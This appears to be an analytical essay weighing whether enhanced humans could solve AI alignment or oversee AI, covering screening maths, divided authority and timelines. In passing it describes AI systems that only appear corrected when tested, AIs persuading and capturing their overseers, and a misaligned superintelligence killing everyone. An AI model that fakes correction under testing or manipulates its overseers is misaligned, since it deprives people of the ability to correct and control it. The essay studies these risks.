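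Moral philosophers are a useful test because they reason about right and wrong for a living. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust reported in 2014 that 60% of the American ethics professors they surveyed thought it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, which was not clearly different from 45% of the professors outside philosophy. A later experiment, which Peter Singer co-authored, did find a change in behaviour. After university students discussed the ethics of eating meat in class, the share of their campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45%, while students who discussed charity didn't change. So an argument can change behaviour somewhat, but the experiment didn't test whether greater intelligence does.

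### Evidence that could decide the dispute

All four of Persson and Savulescu's premises are largely empirical. Evidence could show whether more intelligent people are less likely to want to cause mass harm. Nordic researchers could match army test scores to convictions for planning mass killings, although there would be very few cases. Evidence can't settle how much risk of extinction is worth accepting to cure diseases, or whether caring more about strangers and less about one's family is a moral improvement.

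Hume and Singer also lead to different predictions. If Hume is right that reason is only a tool, raising people's intelligence shouldn't change how much they give to a distant stranger when nobody will know and they will get nothing in return. If Singer is right, they should give more, especially after time to reflect. So far, one-shot games have given conflicting results, and the Swedish register data can't separate concern for others from following norms. A better study would measure anonymous giving in the same people before and after their intelligence rose. It would also test whether the increase made callous people more harmful.

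Even the evidence most favourable to Singer implies that greater intelligence would not transform the worst people. If the whole correlation between compassion and general ability exists because ability increases compassion, and the effect is the same for everyone, a gain of 45 IQ points would move a person from the 2nd percentile of compassion to only about the 11th.

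## Using enhanced people to align or oversee AI

Most people who want to use enhancement to make AI safe don't expect greater intelligence to improve anyone's motives. They think ordinary human motives would be good enough in a much more intelligent person. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI development and then enhance a group of researchers, while Benson-Tilsen would make enhancement available to everyone. A 2026 essay proposes brain implants for a few carefully chosen people.

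### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't solve alignment partly because they can't tell when they have solved it. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares them to alchemists, who often felt sure they were close to turning lead into gold and couldn't distinguish that feeling from real knowledge. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the first failure.

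They don't think AI systems can do the work instead, because an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would be clever enough to be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answer. They would prefer humans a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann, because such people would notice when they were rationalising and would rarely expect a bad idea to work.

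This claim about judgement is the least supported part of the proposal. The proposal's main example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. But Einstein spent about the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares see no major "human alignment" problem because the gain in intelligence would be fairly small. The researchers would only need to become clever enough to design an AI they understood, not stay sane while turning into vast superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that members of any team have their own interests, that this matters much more when the team is building a superintelligence, and that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. Their three conditions (visibly altruistic people, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution) are meant to keep these problems manageable.

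The first two conditions suit adults much better than embryos. An adult can show altruism before the treatment, and doctors can stop it halfway. A project that used embryo selection could judge people's character only after they had grown up, already enhanced. Early altruism is also a weak guarantee of later altruism. In the experiment with Swiss business students, hardly anyone endorsed the selfish division beforehand, but many chose it once they had more power and more to gain. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from the institution, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't describe.

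Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI companies would have to shut down first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. They present enhancement as one of several things to try after the shutdown, and say that people who dislike it can still support the shutdown.

### Enhancement for everyone

Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be impractical and probably wrong to give enhancement only to good people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he assumes that anyone could have it. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He therefore has to show that enhancement would make AI less dangerous even if bad people were enhanced too.

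*HIA and X-risk part 1* first argues that enhancing people's intelligence would weaken the case for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. People hope AGI will cure diseases and make energy and housing cheap, but there would be less reason to gamble on it if millions of geniuses were already working on those problems. It also argues that wide access to enhancement would strengthen the majority who want to restrain dangerous research, whereas a technology that only a few people had might help them escape everyone else's rules. It adds that cleverer AI researchers would find it easier to see that they were building something lethal.

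The last point assumes that very intelligent people follow an argument even when it threatens their careers. Benson-Tilsen admits that such people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. He compares fear of such a danger to fear of a needle that has just been in someone with HIV. People can't see the virus, but they understand it well enough to pull their arm away.

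His list of ways the plan could backfire is longer, though he doesn't believe every item on it. The most serious is that enhancement could speed up the development of AGI. He distinguishes between "Red" research, which scales up existing methods in huge data centres, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Enhancement should speed up Blue research more, because extra intelligence helps most where ideas are scarce. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because someone thinking at home with an ordinary computer is harder to find than a data centre. Regulation would speed up less, because it depends on explaining, negotiating and giving people time to change their minds.

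If enhancing people sped up alignment research and AGI research equally, it would not change which finishes first. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20. In this example, the solution comes first only if enhancement speeds up alignment research more than twice as much as AGI research. Benson-Tilsen suspects that enhancement would speed up AGI research more, because alignment offers fewer useful experiments, is harder to divide among many people, and depends more on patience, humility and other qualities that IQ doesn't capture well.

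He also worries that society would find enhanced people hard to regulate. Teachers might not know how to pass on values to them, and officials might not notice when enhanced people were lying or mistaken. The first people to use a controversial technology may also be unusually reckless. If the first large group formed a close community, its members might share blind spots and stop correcting one another, and the public might trust them too much. The coordination game in which the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome slightly supports this worry.

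His most general worry is about greater ability without greater wisdom. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. If the child also gained an adult's self-control, they would do little damage, but otherwise the result would be a disaster.

### Clever people who ignore the danger

A reader of Benson-Tilsen's list argued that if intelligence produced good judgement about what matters, far more highly intelligent people would work on the risks of AI. The reader estimated that about 11 million people should have IQs above 145 (later estimates in the same discussion were 5 to 8 million) and said that almost none of them do this work.

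One objection is that most very intelligent people ignore the risk from AI. This shows that intelligence isn't enough to make people work on AI safety, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference. If 3,000 people worldwide worked on AI safety and all of them had IQs above 145, they would still be fewer than one in 1,000 of the people that intelligent, even though nobody less intelligent was doing the work. The objection also assumes that everyone who ignores the risk is making a mistake, but some have considered the arguments and disagree.

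Benson-Tilsen replied that good strategic judgement, like solving deep philosophical problems, probably requires both high intelligence and other rare traits that nobody has identified. Greater intelligence would still help people who have those traits. If one person in 1,000 has them, a project that enhances 100 people will probably include nobody suitable, while one that enhances 100,000 would include about 100 suitable people. This is a good reason to want enhancement on a large scale, although a larger scale also means less control over who receives it.

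### Which methods might change values most

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen scored each method for value drift but said he had made the numbers up. His reasons are more useful than the scores. He rated brain emulation worst for drift because it would not start with a working human brain.

To emulate a human brain, engineers would have to copy structures deep in the brain that strongly affect what people want. These structures are more varied than the outer layers and so harder to model accurately. Engineers would fill in the details they didn't know by trial and error until the emulation seemed to work, but its values could still be wrong. An emulation also would not have the limits that keep one person from becoming too powerful, since it could run faster than a brain and on more hardware. Benson-Tilsen warns that even a partly successful emulation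 could be a major step towards AGI.

His reasoning about emulation is convincing, but it is little help in judging the risk from other methods. Dopamine drugs and deep brain stimulation also start with a working human brain, and they have given some patients new desires.

### Implants for a chosen few

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes raising intelligence with brain implants and relying on introspection to keep people's values stable. AI developers can't fully read what a trained system has learned, whereas people have some access to their own minds, and the essay argues that they would have more if they were more intelligent and knew more neuroscience and evolutionary psychology. Every few steps, the implant's software would turn its results back into ordinary brain activity so the user could notice what it was doing. The essay doesn't yet include an algorithm that would do this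 and also greatly improve someone's thinking.

Some patients taking Parkinson's drugs didn't regard their new behaviour as a problem, which is a reason to doubt that enhanced people would recognise troubling changes in themselves. Those patients had no training in looking for such changes, so people who had practised introspection might do better. Researchers could test this by training some patients before they start a dopamine agonist, then comparing how soon trained and untrained patients notice new urges.

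The essay proposes choosing people with long careers of helping others, good introspection, physical signs of empathy, and friends and relatives who speak well of them. Several people would be enhanced together so that none became strange through isolation. A commenter added that candidates should have a history of keeping difficult promises when they expected no reward. The commenter argued that kindness alone might not be enough, because a kind person could come to care more about new beings they might create than about people already alive. The author agreed that keeping promises mattered, but had no principled way to select people for it and could name only one suitable person, Yudkowsky.

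Looking at past conduct is sensible, because a decade of keeping promises when it was hard to is much harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. However, past conduct shows how someone behaved when other people could still hold them to account. The essay proposes that enhanced people carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive action that would stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. That would give a handful of people enormous power over everyone else, and nobody's past shows how they would use it.

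Elon Musk has said that the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, is to help with AI alignment. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* reviewed the arguments for and against this idea and concluded that nobody had explained in enough detail how implants would make AI go well. The 2026 essay explains more about choosing people, but the central technology is still missing.

### Whether people are easier to trust than AI systems

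Some critics reply to all three proposals that making a mind much more intelligent without changing its values *is* the alignment problem, and that using a human mind doesn't solve it. Beren Millidge develops this objection in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*. AI developers can pause a system, return it to an earlier version, test thousands of copies and read much of its reasoning without its noticing, but nobody can do any of this with a person. Developers also need to align only one system, which they can then copy, whereas every enhanced person would be different. Millidge asks what a decent society could do if 10% of them turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over.

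Control over AI is less complete than this comparison suggests. Millidge himself thinks that today's control is probably far from sufficient, and that an AI system that seems to have been corrected may only have learned to look that way when tested. Copying also has a drawback, because every copy of a flawed system has the same flaw.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies to Millidge that similar minds tend to have similar values, so a slightly altered human should still have fairly good ones. Enhanced people would grow up in many families and countries, and no single company would control them. They would also need the same air, food and laws as everyone else. For example, a law that stopped someone from cheating an enhanced person's parents out of their house would protect other people's parents too. Change would also be slow enough for governments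 to keep up.

The points about speed and the spread of power are good, but they apply better to Benson-Tilsen's plan than to a small team that controls AI. The claim about similar minds is less certain, because the mice with altered PDE4B suggest that the effect of a small change doesn't always predict the effect of a larger one.

The defenders' standard for success also matters. The same essay describes a scenario in which enhanced people make the world uninhabitable and kill everyone else. It calls this very bad, but says it "would still be a human future". Most people who want someone to oversee AI would consider that outcome a complete failure.

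Other critics fear that enhancement would amplify the cruelty and will to power that they see in almost everyone. The evidence is mostly against these desires growing stronger, since more intelligent people were less sadistic in the one sample where sadism was measured and show little sign of wanting power more. But enhancement would probably make people better at acting on such desires. One critic would want every enhanced child to have empathy at least 5 SDs above the average, far more than any existing genetic score could provide.

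### Two different jobs

Solving alignment and overseeing AI require different kinds of people. Solving a research problem takes a rare insight, and one person who has it can explain it to the rest. An overseer has to notice warning signs during months when nothing goes wrong, report them when colleagues would rather not know, and resist capture. Capture means coming to serve the interests of the company or AI one is supposed to oversee, perhaps because the company pays well or the AI is persuasive. IQ tests don't measure honesty, vigilance or resistance to capture.

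The difference affects how large a team should be. Suppose 1% of people are dangerously callous and intelligence has nothing to do with it, which is roughly what the dark triad studies suggest. If a project picks its members at random, the chance that a team of *n* people contains nobody like this is

$$0.99^n$$

Suppose also that each enhanced researcher has a 2% chance of finding the key insight, independently of the others.

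| Team size | Chance that nobody is dangerously callous | Chance that somebody finds the insight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

A larger team is much more likely to find a way to align AI, but also to include someone dangerous. It would therefore be safer to have many researchers who control nothing and a few overseers chosen mainly for their character. The overseers would need to be intelligent enough to follow the work, but not the most intelligent people available.

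A commenter on the reply to Millidge thinks it would be tolerable if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them and the psychopaths would also want to solve alignment for their own safety. This is plausible in a large population where nobody has special powers, but much less reassuring if one member of a team can steal a copy of a dangerous AI system.

### Screening

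Screening can help a lot, but how much depends on who applies. Suppose interviews, records and references together reject 80% of callous applicants and 10% of the others. If 1% of applicants are callous, only about 0.2% of those who pass will be, and a team of 100 will contain none with probability 0.80. But a project that offers great intelligence and control over AI may attract people who want power. If 5% of applicants are callous, about 1.2% of those who pass will be, which is slightly worse than picking people at random from the population. The probability that a team of 100 contains no callous people then falls to 0.31.

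Inviting people on the basis of their past conduct would therefore be better than waiting for volunteers. Screeners should also assume they will miss the best liars, who are the callous people most worth catching. They should repeat the checks after enhancement, because the treatment might have changed someone.

In *New cause area* (2026), an online discussion about funding enhancement, one commenter suggested offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept a moral enhancement. The commenter recognised that somebody would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement. A more immediate problem is that no moral enhancement works reliably. If one did, a callous applicant might accept it just to get the cognitive enhancement.

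### Staged enhancement

A project could raise intelligence in small steps and stop if people's behaviour got worse, but each group would have to be large enough to reveal a problem. If none of the first 100 people became dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate a group of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take nearly 300 people with no cases.

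Testers would also have to be able to detect the cases. A callous person who wanted the next upgrade would have a strong reason to behave well until they had received the last one. Testers could offer people chances to cheat that seem private and valuable, though very intelligent people might recognise the tests.

Implants have an advantage over genetic enhancement here, because doctors can switch them off. Commenters on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggested keeping an earlier version of a mind that could inspect the changed one and undo the change. This would require brain emulation, but an implant allows a rough substitute. Before surgery, the person could agree to regular periods with the device off, during which they would review what they had done with it on. They would also have to give someone else the power to enforce this, since they might not want to switch the device off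 later.

### Unenhanced reviewers and divided authority

Yudkowsky and Soares reject AI-written solutions to alignment because people can't check them. Ordinary people might also be unable to check a solution from someone far more intelligent than they are. The hope is that an enhanced human would at least be trying to help, but that depends on the person's motives, which a reviewer is supposed to check.

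Unenhanced reviewers could still require enhanced researchers to break an argument into steps that ordinary experts can follow, or to give formal proofs that a computer can verify. Someone would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the real AI system. Reviewers could also have two separate enhanced teams look for flaws in each other's work. They can check researchers' bank accounts, contacts and past predictions without understanding the research.

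Dividing authority is, in theory, the most promising safeguard. Suppose 1% of overseers are dangerously callous and any one of five can release an AI system. The chance that at least one of the five is callous is about 5%. If three of the five have to agree, the chance that at least three are callous is about 1 in 100,000. But any one overseer should be able to stop a system. A malicious overseer could then cause delays, but delays are usually much less harmful than a dangerous release.

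The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that the overseers go wrong independently, but people who have had the same treatment may not. If there is a 1% chance that the treatment made all five less honest, the risk is back to about 1%, however the votes are counted. A cohesive early group, which worries Benson-Tilsen, poses the same problem. The commenter who would tolerate 1% psychopaths would also feel comfortable leaving the future to about ten enhanced clones of himself. He would give each clone different genetic changes so that they didn't all share a flaw from the editing, but they would still share every flaw he started with. A better panel would include people enhanced by different methods, people from rival countries and several people who have not been enhanced.

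### Whether there is time

*New cause area* estimates that an embryo would take 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, so one chosen in December 2026 would start work between about 2047 and 2052. Today's embryo selection would add only a few IQ points. Millidge expects the technology for very large gains to take another 15 to 30 years, and the whole process, including the children growing up, to take 40 to 50 years. One advocate thinks $200 million to $1 billion could produce the technology within 5 to 10 years, but the children would still need two decades to grow up.

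Millidge points out that AI developers can release a new model within hours or days, whereas a breakthrough in biology can take decades to come into wide use. He says that even ten years now counts as a long forecast for AI.

The defenders' fullest reply is *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), where "reprogenetics" means choosing or editing genes before birth. It concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be very confident that it will. One reason it gives is that AI systems mostly reproduce skills from human data and are poor at coming up with good new concepts. Another is that AI won't greatly speed up the most important research. A commenter disputed both points, and argued that training by trial and error can give AI systems skills that the people who set the tasks lacked. The commenter also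 thought the best systems could already produce strong technical results, and expected those of 2031 to be able to learn to build their successors automatically. AGI could still take decades, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. The FAQ says it probably wouldn't be much faster overall, because nobody knows how to make an adult much more intelligent and each experiment could take months or years. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), Carl Shulman argued that even if adult enhancement worked, people couldn't keep up with AI for more than a few weeks or months, because AI would keep improving rapidly while human brains stayed much the same. He thought the benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as aligning the first powerful systems. His argument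 leaves room for enhanced people to help solve alignment, but it counts against plans for them to oversee AI for years.

The FAQ also argues that starting now is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people would end the danger as soon as they were ready. Having them ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then reduces the risk of extinction by

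$$(1-h)^{40}-(1-h)^{50}$$

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Reduction in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 percentage points |

The FAQ gives the results for 5% and 10%. At 20% a year, the benefit almost disappears, though even one percentage point would represent tens of millions of lives. The formula also holds only if enhancement is certain to work. If enhancement had a one in five chance of ending the danger, every figure in the last column would be a fifth as large, and any chance that enhanced people sped up AGI or seized power would reduce them further.

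A long pause in AI development would change this. Suppose the chance of AGI is 20% a year for three years, and then an international agreement cuts it to 2%. Having enhanced people ready ten years earlier is worth about 4 percentage points, even though AGI was just as close at the start. The FAQ adds that a pause needs a safe way to end, and that enhanced researchers might provide one. That is a good argument for starting the biological work early if a pause of several decades is likely, but a weak one if it would last only a few years.
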